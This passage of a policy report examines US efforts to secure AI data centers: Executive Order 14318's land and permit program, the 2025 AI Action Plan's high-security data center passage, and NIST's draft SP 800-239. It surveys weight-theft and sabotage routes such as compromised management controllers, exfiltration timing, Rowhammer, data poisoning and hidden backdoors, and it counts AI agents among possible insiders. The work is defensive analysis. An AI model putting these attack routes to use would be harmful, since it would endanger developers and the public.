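On July 23, 2025, the same day his administration released its AI Action Plan, Trump replaced Biden's order with Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), which aimed to get data centers built faster. The new order kept the offer of federal land and extended help with permits to projects on private land. It dropped nearly all the security requirements that Biden had wanted in the leases.

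### What Executive Order 14318 offers

The order covers data centers that add more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand for training AI, running finished models, simulation or generating synthetic data. A data center becomes a "Qualifying Project" if it meets any one of four tests:

- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending
- it adds more than 100 megawatts of electrical load
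- it "protects national security"
- the Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy designates it.

The second test nearly repeats the definition, so practically every data center the order covers qualifies automatically. The national security test matters more for smaller projects that can also qualify, such as factories that make data center components, but the order doesn't explain what a project must do to protect national security. A data center that only handles chatbot requests gets the same help as one that trains frontier models.

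Most of that help concerns permits. Federal agencies normally have to study the environmental effects of their major actions, and the order directs them to find or create exemptions for types of projects that usually do little harm. It also presumes that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost doesn't give the government substantial control, so the aid alone doesn't trigger a study. The Environmental Protection Agency must revise its rules to speed up permits and must identify polluted industrial sites that developers could reuse.

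The order also requires the Commerce Secretary to launch an initiative to support qualifying projects financially, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives, but it provides no money for this. Biden had expected companies to pay for everything themselves.

The Institute for Progress had wanted the government to offer help such as faster permits in exchange for security commitments. Trump's order makes faster permits available to any large AI data center, including those on private land, without requiring security commitments. Developers therefore have even less reason to accept strict security terms to get a federal site.

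The word "security" appears five times in the order. Two uses are in the statement of purpose, one is in the qualifying test, and one is in a condition that financial support be consistent with national security. The fifth is in a clause that makes leases on military bases "subject to security and force protection considerations". Force protection means keeping troops, their families and base facilities safe. A commander could cite the clause to turn away a tenant whose construction crews might endanger the base, but it doesn't require the tenant to protect an AI model.

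| Biden's order | Trump's order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Defense and Energy sites for frontier data centers | Defense, Energy and Interior land for large AI projects, with no deadline | Survived |
| Faster permits on federal sites | Faster permits for large projects on any land | Survived and expanded |
| Applicants describe the frontier training they plan | Training and running models count equally | Weakened |
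| Tenants assess their models and may have to give agencies access | Leases on bases must support the military's energy, workforce and mission needs | Weakened |
| Hardware protection rules, with penalties | "Security and force protection considerations" on bases | Weakened |
| Security plans from applicants, considered in selection | None | Vanished |
| Lease standards that protect model weights | None | Vanished |
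| Joint model tests with the AI Safety Institute | None | Vanished |
| Disclosure of funders and power to exclude people | None | Vanished |

The Energy Secretary can still put any of these terms in a lease. Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power* traces the department's leasing power to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and, for unneeded property at sites like Paducah, a 1993 law known as the Hall Amendment. The revocation left both laws in force but removed the instruction to use them for AI security. The Action Plan called for AI infrastructure free of foreign adversaries' equipment, but it doesn't bind the officials who draft leases.

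### Four sites and a fifth

On July 24, 2025, the day after Trump signed the order, Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose four of the 16 sites from the April request for information. All four have a nuclear past. The department then asked for proposals at each site and encouraged developers to bring new power generation, preferably nuclear or geothermal.

| Site | Proposals requested | Land on offer | What followed |
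|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho National Laboratory | September 8, 2025 | About 100,000 acres, with 44,000 prioritized | The department planned to announce winners by December 19, 2025 |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | September 30, 2025 | 245 acres in two areas | The department turned the proposals down "for now" in 2026 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | September 30, 2025 | Over 3,100 acres, with 250 to 450 to be leased | Lease talks with the contractor Amentum from July 2026 |
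| Paducah, Kentucky | November 4, 2025 | About 785 acres | Investment firm Brookfield chosen in July 2026 |

Joel Bradburne, an Energy Department official, said Oak Ridge would play a role in "Manhattan Project 2.0". The original project enriched uranium there, but this time the government was offering only the land. Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* on August 26, 2026, that the department had received proposals but would not accept them for now. A spokesman said the department would focus on completing and signing leases at Paducah and at Portsmouth, Ohio. He gave no other reason and didn't rule out data centers at Oak Ridge later.

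The largest project is at Portsmouth, another former uranium plant, which was not one of Wright's four sites. According to Rigzone's *DOE, Private Partners Launch $100B Data Center Project in Kentucky*, the department is working there with the utility American Electric Power and a consortium led by the Japanese investment group SoftBank. They plan to build a ten-gigawatt data center and 9.2 gigawatts of gas power on department land, with $33.3 billion in Japanese funding for the power plants under a trade agreement.

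Japanese investment is not alarming in itself, since Japan is a close ally. But foreign investors are interested in these sites, and Trump's order does not require officials to ask who is funding them.

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) describes a privately funded project at Paducah costing more than $100 billion. Brookfield would develop and run a 1.8-gigawatt campus, and NextEra would power it with new gas plants and batteries. The department expects construction to finish in 2031, while the developers say 2032. In April 2025 the department had hoped to have data centers operating on its land by the end of 2027.

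Savannah River belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project* reports plans for a one-gigawatt data center with about two gigawatts of its own power generation, first from gas and later from nuclear. Amentum would lease the land in phases.

The Portsmouth, Paducah and Savannah River plans total 12.8 gigawatts, most of which depends on Portsmouth. That total is about twice what Biden's order would have produced from six one-gigawatt sites.

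### What developers had to offer

Under all four requests, a company leases the land "as is", then pays to design, build, run and eventually remove the data center. The Department of Energy's announcement for Oak Ridge, *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*, said officials would judge proposals on technological readiness, financial viability and plans for permits. Under Biden's order, they would also have had to consider the applicant's security measures.

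The department's objectives for Idaho do include "secure, scalable and energy- and water-efficient infrastructure", according to *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025), a client summary from the law firm Holland & Knight. The summary gives no standard for "secure", so a developer could reasonably promise ordinary commercial security and claim to have met the goal.

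The government also didn't reserve any computing power for itself. Applicants in Idaho could discuss supplying computing or data services to the department and could offer to pay part of the rent in kind, though officials expected mostly cash. Perkins Coie found that none of the four requests included a purchase of goods or services by the department. It thought agencies might still become customers, since several sites are near national laboratories.

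NNSA said any final agreement at Savannah River would depend on "safety and security evaluations", permits, and successful negotiations. NNSA has good reason to check whether thousands of construction workers and a large commercial tenant would endanger its nuclear work. But a data center could pass an evaluation of that risk even if its own network were easy to break into.

Perkins Coie and Holland & Knight don't mention limits on foreign ownership, rules for suppliers, a cybersecurity standard, staff vetting or protection for model weights. Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*, which covers the department's briefing for Idaho bidders, doesn't mention them either. The three law firms were advising potential bidders, who would have wanted to know about anything as expensive as an isolated network, so the department probably did not demand one. The requests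 could still contain smaller requirements, such as a ban on certain investors or rules for site badges, that a short summary for clients might omit.

The department can also add security terms while it negotiates the leases. Perkins Coie expected those negotiations to be complex and wasn't sure developers would find the government's terms commercially acceptable.

### Leases on military bases

Trump's order directs the Secretary of Defense to offer land on military bases through competitive leases, but only "as and when" the Secretary considers this necessary or desirable. The Secretary can therefore comply without leasing any land. In October 2025, the Air Force invited proposals for AI data centers at five bases, including Edwards in California and Robins in Georgia.

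The order relies mainly on section 2667 of the law governing the armed forces, which lets the Army, Navy and Air Force lease out land they don't currently need. These leases normally last no more than five years and let the government cancel at any time. A base commander could make a tenant fix poor security by threatening to cancel the lease.

But the head of the service can waive both limits to serve national defense or the public interest. Anyone lending billions of dollars for a data center would almost certainly insist on both waivers. The government would then have to rely on whatever security duties it had written into the lease and on its ordinary control over who enters the base.

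Military land may also attract tenants who want military contracts. A commercial data center on a base can sell computing to the Pentagon under a contract separate from its lease. That contract could require the data center to meet military security rules, though normally only for the Pentagon's work.

### Whether anyone plans frontier training there

The Energy Department allows frontier training on its sites but doesn't require it. The Idaho request covered "training and/or inference" (inference is running a finished model). It also invited projects that would quickly build a data center to meet commercial demand, then add computing and power later.

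The future users of the Paducah site were still unknown when the department announced the project. WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026) quotes a Brookfield spokesman as saying talks with commercial partners about using the space were continuing. The Savannah River group includes DC BLOX, which runs data centers in the Southeast for large cloud companies and other businesses. It describes the site as "securing the high-density computing power" that new technology needs, using "securing" to mean "obtaining."

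Portsmouth is the most plausible site for frontier training. Its planned capacity is ten gigawatts, twice the five that Chhabra expected a leading training site to need by around 2028. SoftBank is already OpenAI's partner in Stargate, which makes OpenAI a natural candidate to train models at Portsmouth but doesn't commit it to doing so.

The Paducah campus is smaller, with a computing load of just over 1.2 gigawatts when complete, according to POWER's *Brookfield, NextEra to Develop $100B Data Center Campus at DOE's Paducah Site*. A company could train a very capable model with that much power today, but perhaps not a frontier model in 2032. If Aschenbrenner was right to expect AGI by about 2027, the campus would be finished too late to protect the first such system, although parts of it may open sooner.

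Biden's order left a gap for AI developers who rent from a leaseholder, and Paducah could also have this gap. Brookfield would lease space to a commercial partner, which might then rent computing to a developer. Brookfield expects about 70 percent of the $100 billion to be spent on equipment such as servers and chips, so most of the supply chain risk lies in purchases that the tenants may make themselves.

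### Why a federal fence doesn't isolate a data center

An AI company could put its computers on a nuclear reservation and still connect them to the internet, which would give hackers a way in that guards at the gate could not block. In Idaho, the Department of Energy would not supply a fiber connection and told developers to find their own network providers. At Paducah, it advertised the existing fiber as one of the site's advantages.

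Some of the land is also outside the gates. One of the two areas offered at Oak Ridge was beside a highway intersection, and the other included 83 acres of a national historical park. The law lets the department lease out property at Paducah because the department no longer needs it, so the parcels it offers are often the ones it has the least reason to guard.

Other people will also keep entering the site. The department expects the cleanup at Paducah to last until 2065, and the campus would need about 8,000 construction workers and then 600 permanent staff. A guard can check their badges, but a technician who replaces parts in a commercial data center normally does not need a security clearance.

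Storing a company's model weights in a building on a military base does not make them classified. An agency might approve one hall for classified government work and leave the rest of the building under the company's own rules.

A federal site can still help against certain attacks. A wide strip of controlled land makes it harder to watch a building, pick up stray signals from its machines or drive a truck bomb up to the wall. Nearby guards may also respond faster than local police. These advantages matter given the cheap sabotage that special forces operators described to the Harrises, but they do much less against a drone and nothing against an employee who copies the weights or a flaw that someone hid in a chip before delivery.

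| Question | Executive Order 14318 and the land program |
|---|---|
| Does it cover frontier training? | It allows training but doesn't require it; Paducah had no announced tenant in July 2026 |
| Which attacker must be withstood? | None named in the order |
| Is isolation required? | Not by the order; Idaho developers arrange their own outside connections |
| Are staff vetted? | The order doesn't require it; sites and leases may set their own access rules |
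| What does the state fund, host or run? | It offers land, faster permits and possible financial support; companies build, own and run the data centers |
| Is anyone bound, with money and a date? | Agencies, with dates for some permit work; tenants once they sign; no new money |

When Pounds reported on the program in late August 2026, the department had not yet signed the Portsmouth and Paducah leases. It could still ask for the protections that Biden's order would have required, but the developers had already announced their budgets and power plants, and they could point out that security had not been a condition when they applied. NSPM-11, Trump's June 2026 memorandum on national security AI, offers a cheaper option for a future tenant that trains frontier models, since it directs agencies to help willing companies improve data center security and vet staff. The tenant could accept that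 help at Portsmouth or at a private site in Texas.

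## High-security data centers in the 2025 AI Action Plan

The AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, calls for data centers that run AI for the military and the intelligence agencies to be able to withstand attacks by the most capable foreign governments. Neither NSM-25 nor Biden's order on federal sites had specified such a strong attacker. The requirement doesn't cover the private data centers where companies train frontier models.

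### The passage on high-security data centers

The section "Build High-Security Data Centers for Military and Intelligence Community Usage" is on page 16 of the official edition (White House, 2025), between sections on chip factories and on training workers such as electricians.

The 2025 AI Action Plan says agencies will probably use AI with some of the US government's most sensitive data, because AI systems are already well suited to processing raw intelligence data and future systems may be able to do much more. It therefore says the data centers that run these models must resist attacks by "the most determined and capable nation-state actors".

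Two recommended actions follow:

- create new technical standards for high-security AI data centers
- advance agencies' adoption of classified computing environments that support "scalable and secure AI workloads".

The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council (NSC) and NIST, including CAISI, would lead the work on standards. They would work with industry and, "as appropriate", with federally funded research and development centers, which outside organizations run for the government. RAND operates several of these centers, so people who know its security levels well could help write the standards. The plan does not name a leader for the second action.

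Neither action calls for building anything, although the heading begins with "Build". An agency could carry out both by helping to write a standard and renting space on an existing classified cloud.

The words "determined" and "capable" closely match RAND's description of the attacker for SL5, but the passage doesn't mention RAND, numbered security levels or specific measures. RAND thought in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable, so the passage uses "must" for something that engineers still had to work out.

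This passage of the AI Action Plan also differs from RAND's work in what it aims to protect, which is the government's secret data rather than model weights. A company that trains a model on public text holds none of that data, so the plan's stated reason for high security doesn't apply to the company's training cluster, however dangerous the model might be.

### Deployment without training

The requirement to resist attacks by the strongest states applies to data centers where models are deployed, and the passage doesn't mention training. Dean Ball, the White House adviser who drafted the plan, discussed the requirement shortly after leaving the government, in the Statecraft interview *How to Write the AI Action Plan*. He said it concerns data centers that the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies specifically contract for, and is "not security regulation about private data centers".

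The two actions are worded more broadly than the sentence about attackers. "AI workloads" could include some training, such as fine-tuning a commercial model on classified reports. The new weights might reveal parts of those reports, so they would need the same protection as the reports. But fine-tuning takes far less computing power than training a frontier model from scratch.

Suppose a company trains a model at a private site in Texas with SL3 security, and an intelligence agency installs a copy in a data center that meets the new standard. A foreign spy service that wants the agency's secrets has to attack the more secure data center. If it only wants the model, it can steal the same weights from the Texas site, which the agency's spending does nothing to protect.

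Weak security in Texas could also harm the agency. If an attacker poisons the training data or tampers with the weights, agency staff may carry the corrupted model into the secure site themselves. An isolated network would make it hard for the model to send secrets out, but the model could still misread certain reports in the attacker's favor.

The plan partly addresses this elsewhere by mentioning data poisoning and recommending that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence publish a standard on AI assurance (checking that a system works as intended). Such checks might miss a well-hidden flaw. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, the Institute for Progress (IFP) warned that there was no reliable way to detect backdoors in open-source models.

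There are still good reasons to start with the government's own computing. Agencies already control their secret data and can write security terms into contracts without a new law. Nevo's pilot sites would also have served government customers first. A standard that works for an intelligence agency could later help a private developer, and NIST's 2026 follow-up draft is open to companies that want to use it. But the Action Plan doesn't explain how the protection would reach commercial training, whereas Nevo's plan had a later stage for larger sites.

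### The plan's security measures for private data centers

A separate section on protecting "commercial and government AI innovations" recommends that the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and other agencies work with leading private AI developers to protect their innovations from "malicious cyber actors, insider threats, and others". The recommendation could cover a training cluster, the weights and the algorithmic secrets that worried Aschenbrenner. But it sets no level of protection, and a developer can decline the help.

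The plan's second measure calls for the "domestic AI computing stack" to consist of American products, and for the energy and telecommunications systems that support AI to be free of foreign adversaries' technology, including software. This would apply to private data centers whether they are used for training or deployment.

The plan doesn't assign this task to an agency, but a 2019 executive order already lets the Commerce Department block or set conditions on the import or use of communications technology from foreign adversaries. Geoff Gertz of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed to the order in the center's *Noteworthy* (2025) and thought the plan might signal that a long-awaited rule for data centers was coming. Of the plan's measures for private sites, this measure has the clearest route to a binding requirement.

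A ban based on where equipment comes from would still leave attackers many ways in. It wouldn't stop a hacker from exploiting a flaw in American software. It also wouldn't cover the server management chips that worried the Harrises, because those come mostly from Taiwan, which isn't an adversary. The preference for American products might exclude them, but officials could hardly apply it that strictly to advanced AI chips, which also come mostly from Taiwan.

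To prepare the military for war, the third measure would have the Defense Department negotiate agreements with cloud companies and other operators for priority access to their computing power in a national emergency. The agreements would work roughly like a DX rating, but for time on existing machines instead of goods, and with terms settled in advance.

The emergency measure doesn't fit well with the high-security passage. In a major war, the Pentagon would need extra computing most when foreign states had the strongest reasons to attack it. If commercial sites did not already meet the new standard, the military would have to keep its most sensitive work off them or accept more risk. Adding guards might take days, but replacing suspect components or redesigning a network would take much longer. The plan doesn't recommend that operators prepare their sites beforehand.

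### What the consultation asked for

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked for public comments on the plan in February 2025. Just Security reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several think tanks replied before the March 15 deadline. OSTP received just over 10,000 comments.

Anthropic (2025) made some of the most specific requests about security. It wanted NIST to write new cyber and physical security standards for "AI training and inference clusters", so its proposal covered the training sites that the plan's passage leaves out. It also recommended faster security clearances for industry staff, encryption that protects model weights even while a chip is using them, and a study of the stricter security that highly autonomous models might need.

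Anthropic linked model theft to US export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips. A thief barred from buying those chips could still get a model trained on them, so one successful theft could undo much of what the controls achieve. This is a strong reason to protect training sites, but Anthropic, as a developer, would also benefit from federal help with its security costs and from tighter limits on Chinese competitors.

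IFP proposed "a pilot highly secure data center" as one of several research projects. Concerned about sabotage as well as theft, it wanted the government to fund tamper-resistant enclosures for chips and servers. As a first step, it suggested making existing federal security standards, including FedRAMP's high-impact rules, mandatory for the most advanced AI infrastructure. It warned that these standards would not fully protect against the most sophisticated attackers, and it wanted the government to help companies directly with design, staff screening and test attacks.

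According to The Washington Times (2025), the proposals that Lehane (2025) submitted for OpenAI emphasized changes to regulation, export controls and copyright.

The table compares the main security requests with the plan.

| Request | Who made it | What the plan contains |
|---|---|---|
| Security standards for training and deployment sites | Anthropic | New standards, in a passage about military and intelligence use |
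| Channels for sharing threat information with AI labs | Anthropic | A center for sharing AI threat information across critical infrastructure, and general collaboration with developers |
| Faster clearances for industry staff | Anthropic | Nothing |
| Purchasing rules that reward better security | Anthropic | Nothing; the plan would use purchasing rules against "ideological bias" |
| Security commitments in return for federal help | IFP | Federal land and faster permits, with limits on foreign equipment |
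| A pilot high-security data center | IFP | A heading about building such centers, but no pilot among the actions |

The purchasing row shows that the administration was willing to use government contracts to influence private developers. The plan recommends that agencies buy large language models only from companies that keep them objective. The administration could have added security conditions to the same contracts, such as requirements for how a company protects its training site.

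### Dean Ball's account of the drafting

Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, published after the release, states that many of the plan's recommendations reflect Anthropic's submission. The standards request looks similar in both the submission and the plan, and the administration had the submission more than four months before it published the plan. But Anthropic's statement covers the plan as a whole and doesn't establish that the company inspired this passage.

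Ball, who was in a better position to know, didn't trace the high-security passage to any submission in either of two interviews. In Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball (2025), an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws*, he recalled finishing the first draft by late April or early May, within about two months of the deadline for comments. He told Statecraft that some comments had been extremely useful and gave data center power as an example. He also said he had done most of his research before joining the White House.

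Personal connections don't settle the question either. Ball had worked with the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and returned to it afterwards. The foundation's *Developing an AI Action Plan* recommended replacing Biden's order on federal sites with one that dropped the clean energy rules and created special zones for very large AI clusters. Trump replaced the order and dropped those rules, but Ball told Statecraft that he wanted to "turn down the volume" on federal land because he didn't think a lack of land was holding the industry back.

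Ball also explained why he disliked IFP's idea of exchanging land for security. He agreed that cybersecurity guarantees mattered, but he said the government can write anything it likes into a lease, and he expected it to be a bad landlord. This helps explain why the plan offered federal land without the terms IFP wanted. Statecraft, whose host works at IFP, added a note that the Energy Department later required a security plan in its September 2025 request for proposals in Idaho, although Trump's order hadn't called for one.

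For each part of the plan, including the high-security passage, Ball sent the explanatory paragraph and the recommended actions to the agencies involved, then negotiated changes. He recalled that every agency wanted to be mentioned in every action. That may be why the plan names four leaders for the standards, which makes it harder to hold any one of them responsible for a delay.

The NSC, one of the four, had also lost much of its technology work before the plan came out. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, then also acting national security adviser, reorganized the NSC in late May 2025. According to Ball, OSTP inherited many of the council's technology tasks, and anything related to AI came to him by default. The passage nevertheless names the NSC as a leader and leaves out OSTP.

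Ball was unsure whether the government should revise its existing standards for secure data centers or discard them. He had heard people argue that private data centers might be more secure than classified ones, because officials don't update the rules for classified centers and compliance becomes box-ticking. He didn't identify these people or give an example. If they are right, an agency could move its AI to a classified network, follow every rule and still not be as secure as the plan requires.

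He admitted that parts of the plan were vague because the government needed more than three months to discuss them. He had also limited the plan to actions that agencies could take with their existing powers and budgets, which excluded anything like the "tens of billions" of dollars that Nevo wanted for government-owned sites.

According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Pushes White House For Major Energy Buildout*, OpenAI proposed private investment as another source of money in October 2025. Under its "Classified Stargate" proposal, investors would pay for data centers that the government accredits for classified AI work. This would suit the plan's second action well, but it would not cover ordinary commercial training.

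Ball told Statecraft that a high-security data center was one of the plan's hardest items to carry out, for political and technical reasons. He thought agencies mainly carry out instructions that have deadlines, and suggested scheduling a visit by the President or Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth so that a site would have to be ready. The plan's passage on these data centers sets no deadline. Ball left the government in August 2025, less than a month after the plan came out.

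### Whom the plan binds

The plan isn't formally binding, as the law firm Latham & Watkins reminded clients. In Ball's words, it contains no "shalls". The answers below cover all four of the plan's relevant passages.

| Question | AI Action Plan (2025) |
|---|---|
| Does it cover frontier training? | Only through voluntary help for developers and limits on foreign equipment |
| Which attacker must be withstood? | The most determined and capable states, at government data centers; no level for private ones |
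| Is isolation required? | Not by the plan; existing rules may require it for classified systems |
| Are staff vetted? | No new requirement; classified work already needs clearances |
| What does the state fund, host or run? | Classified computing for its own use, from existing budgets |
| Is anyone bound, with money and a date? | No |

### Analysts' reactions

CNAS researchers published comments on the plan the day it came out. Their shortened version of the text left out the passage on high-security data centers. Their main comment on protecting frontier models was about the help for private developers.

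Janet Egan, a senior fellow at CNAS, expected foreign states to try harder to steal American models as the models became more expensive and the American lead grew. She argued that companies can't respond properly on their own because they lack the government's intelligence about threats. She thought the planned collaboration would help, but added that "mandatory requirements may ultimately be needed."

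Egan didn't specify what those requirements should be or when they would become necessary. Her first point is easier to act on because agencies already have the authority to share intelligence. A general security mandate for private training sites would probably need a new law, and the same plan promises to free AI companies from "bureaucratic red tape".

She also wanted the help to reach the owners and operators of AI data centers. The plan's action mentions only developers, many of which rent their computing from another company. Even with excellent advice from the NSA, such a developer could still depend on that company to screen the technicians, inspect the servers and guard the building.

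## From the Action Plan to NIST's data center security guidance

On July 27, 2026, just over a year after the AI Action Plan called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers, NIST published a draft of Special Publication 800-239 for comment. The draft, by Guo and Tomlinson, cites the plan's request in its introduction. It analyzes threats and suggests some defenses, as groundwork for security guidelines that NIST has yet to write.

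The plan's passage was about data centers that run AI for the military and intelligence agencies. Guo and Tomlinson drop that limit and describe high-security AI data centers as places that both train and run models, so their analysis covers a private training cluster. But NIST's guidance doesn't cover national security systems unless the officials in charge of them approve, so the military and intelligence agencies can ignore the draft.

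### NIST's route to a standard

On March 27, 2026, NIST (2026) told an outside advisory committee that it planned to hold a workshop, identify where existing data center standards fall short for AI, draft a baseline standard with "higher-security add-ons", and publish an overlay. An overlay adapts an existing list of security requirements to a particular kind of system. The list could come from SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of security controls, the safeguards an organization uses to protect a system.

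NIST also planned to balance security against construction delays and "operational friction", the same drawbacks that RAND's experts had disagreed about. The presentation gave no dates for the standard or the overlay.

The add-ons could work a little like RAND's security levels. An ordinary cloud company would follow the baseline, and a developer worried about foreign intelligence services would add stricter controls. NIST hasn't said which attackers the add-ons would have to stop.

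NIST started from its work on supercomputers, which are similar in design to AI data centers. In 2024 it published a guide that divides a supercomputer into four zones. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata et al., 2025) then adapted 60 security controls for these machines. Guo and Licata's co-authors came from the Defense Department, NASA and national laboratories including Los Alamos and Sandia.

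That overlay builds on NIST's "moderate" set of controls, meant for systems whose failure would do serious harm. NIST also has a stricter "high" set. The moderate set may suit a university supercomputer, but it is a weak starting point for a cluster that holds a model China badly wants. Guo and Tomlinson intend to draw on the overlay for a version covering AI data centers, but they don't specify which set that version will use.

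*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, suggested a similar division of labor. NIST's Computer Security Division, where Guo works, would develop a standard with CAISI and the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security. The Action Plan names most of the same bodies, so the resemblance isn't good evidence that IAPS influenced NIST.

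### Why ordinary standards fit training clusters badly

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* came out in February 2026, five months before NIST's draft. The report compares widely used standards, including SP 800-53 and the international standard ISO 27001, with the needs of a single-owner, single-tenant data center that trains frontier models. It concludes that the standards work well in the settings they were written for but were not designed for AI training.

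Most of these standards assume that the important traffic flows into and out of the data center. An operator puts firewalls at the edge, divides the inside into segments, and inspects the data that passes between segments. In a training cluster, most traffic runs between the chips, at speeds ordinary inspection equipment can't handle. The Foundation for American Innovation found that these networks lack the places where an operator would normally inspect or block traffic.

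Part of the reason is remote direct memory access, which Guo and Tomlinson list among the features of AI networks. It lets one machine read or write another machine's memory without going through that machine's operating system. Security software usually runs in or on top of the operating system, so it may not detect the transfer.

Responding to an attack is also harder. An office administrator who suspects that someone has hacked a server can unplug it and investigate, but unplugging machines in a training cluster may stop the whole run. If a company pays $2 an hour for each of 100,000 chips, a day's pause wastes $4.8 million. Managers will want strong evidence before they agree to a pause, which gives an intruder more time.

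The foundation found other gaps. Existing standards don't adequately protect checkpoints, the saved copies of a model that let a training run resume after a failure. An attacker who takes over the network that administrators use to control the servers can spread across the cluster. Few suppliers make the specialized chips and network equipment, so buyers have little power to demand better security from them. Standards outside classified settings rarely include enough protection against stray electromagnetic signals.

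As a temporary solution, the foundation recommended an overlay that starts from NIST's high set of controls, which is stricter than the set NIST's supercomputer overlay starts from.

The analysis leaves out data centers with several tenants and those that serve finished models, because each would complicate the problem. This is a significant limit, since many developers rent their computing. Guo and Tomlinson cover both cases, but in less detail than an operator would need.

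### Following the weights through the four zones

Guo and Tomlinson divide an AI data center into four zones: computing, data storage, management and access. Model weights can pass through all four.

The weights originate in the computing zone, where fast memory beside each chip holds the data the chip is processing. Chips exchange updates within a rack and across the building. If several customers share the hardware, one customer may be able to read data left in a chip's memory by the previous customer's job. An attacker might also escape from a virtual machine, the software partition that separates customers' work.

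Someone who only wants to sabotage the model could instead use Rowhammer, an attack that changes stored data by repeatedly accessing nearby memory. Researchers have shown that it can badly damage the accuracy of models running on AI chips. Defective chips can also produce wrong results without any attacker, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that many of these chips pass the manufacturer's tests.

To protect the computing zone, they recommend a hardware root of trust, a component that checks software before it runs. They also recommend confidential computing, which processes data in a protected part of the chip that the operating system and data center staff should not be able to read.

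Next, the training software saves a checkpoint in the storage zone. Hardware in the largest AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, so developers save checkpoints often. Each one contains a copy of the weights that a thief could take.

Guo and Tomlinson discuss checkpoints mainly as a way to recover from failures. They offer general measures against theft, such as recording who has used which version of a model. They consider it very important to decide how much protection raw data, intermediate data and model weights each need, but they don't set those levels. The Foundation for American Innovation is more specific and proposes strong access controls for any system that stores checkpoints.

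Administrators control the cluster from the management zone. Its network connects to the baseboard management controller in each server, the small chip that the Harrises considered an excellent target for Chinese intelligence. Guo and Tomlinson explain that this chip can change a server's startup settings and install firmware, the low-level software built into hardware. Attackers can take control of the chip in several known ways and use it to get into the server. They could then reach the weights without going through the customer gateway. Malicious firmware can also survive if staff reinstall the operating system or replace the disks.

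The draft's main defense against intruders who are already inside is "zero trust", which requires every user, device and program to prove its identity and permissions continuously. Guo and Tomlinson also want a person to give final approval for critical actions, such as putting a model into production. This could prevent an employee from releasing the wrong model by mistake, but a thief copying a checkpoint would not request approval.

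The weights can leave through the access zone, which connects the data center to outside networks. A data transfer node there moves large files in and out at high speed. A developer might use it to send the finished model to another site for customers, but a thief might also use it to steal the weights. Guo and Tomlinson call monitoring and logging at this point essential.

Customers reach the model through a separate AI gateway and normally receive only the model's answers. Even if the weight files are perfectly protected, a rival can ask huge numbers of questions and train an imitation on the replies. The draft suggests logging the requests and using AI to screen them.

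Large training runs may also send data between sites. Microsoft, for example, connects data centers in different places with dedicated fiber-optic cables so that they can train one model together. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers could intercept or alter the traffic on such connections, but none of the solutions they list is specific to this problem.

### Air gaps and limits on outgoing data

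The draft mentions air gaps once, in a passage about privacy and compliance. Guo and Tomlinson write that data centers must use several layers of security, including encryption, access management and "sometimes physical air-gapping", to keep training data "untainted and legally compliant". They don't explain when an operator needs an air gap, and the chapter on solutions doesn't mention one.

The draft also has only one sentence on limiting the speed of data leaving a site, which says that at "some high-security AI data centers" the gateways for incoming and outgoing data "can be rate-limited" to improve security. It doesn't give a speed or define which data centers count as high-security. It separately lists rate limiting as a feature of the AI gateway, but rate limiting there normally restricts how often a customer can send requests.

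At 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy the two-terabyte model in about 27 minutes. At one megabit per second, copying it would take about six months, and someone might notice in that time. The thief could shorten the transfer by storing each weight with fewer digits, though this would reduce the model's quality somewhat. Without a specified maximum speed, an operator could set the limit too high to be useful.

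### The draft's scope and legal force

Guo and Tomlinson cover only the computing environment. They leave the site perimeter, the building, the systems that control power and cooling, the supply chain and personnel to a related effort. As a result, the draft only partly addresses some of the most serious threats they describe. For example, they warn that states may plant hidden flaws in hardware before delivery, but they don't tell operators how to choose or inspect suppliers.

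The draft has the same gap on insiders. Guo and Tomlinson recognize that employees, contractors and administrators could steal or sabotage models, and they count autonomous AI agents as insiders too. Technical controls can limit what such a person or agent does, but the draft doesn't cover background checks or rules on who may enter the building.

Private companies don't have to follow NIST's guidance, but the law firm Wiley Rein warned clients in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that the final version could still apply to them through contracts. The FedRAMP program already requires companies that sell cloud services to the government to follow controls from SP 800-53. If agencies treated the new guidance the same way, a developer that wanted their business would have to follow it, though probably only for the systems covered by the contract.

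Wiley Rein also noted that the draft puts more responsibility on data center operators than on tenants or the companies that own the models. A developer that rents computing capacity would therefore depend heavily on the operator to follow the guidance.

| Question | NIST's draft SP 800-239 (2026) |
|---|---|
| Does it cover frontier training? | Yes, as part of AI training and deployment in general |
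| Which attacker must be withstood? | It discusses criminals, spies and state-sponsored attackers, with no level of capability |
| Is isolation required? | No; it mentions air gaps "sometimes" and optional limits on outgoing data |
| Are staff vetted? | Not in this draft; a related effort will cover personnel |
| What does the state fund, host or run? | Nothing beyond NIST's own work on the guidance |
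| Is anyone bound, with money and a date? | No |

### How the SL5 Task Force's standard differs

Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of the SL5 standard in March 2026, four months before NIST's draft. Former officials contributed, but the standard has no government backing. Its 43 controls focus on buildings, hardware and staffing because these take years to prepare.

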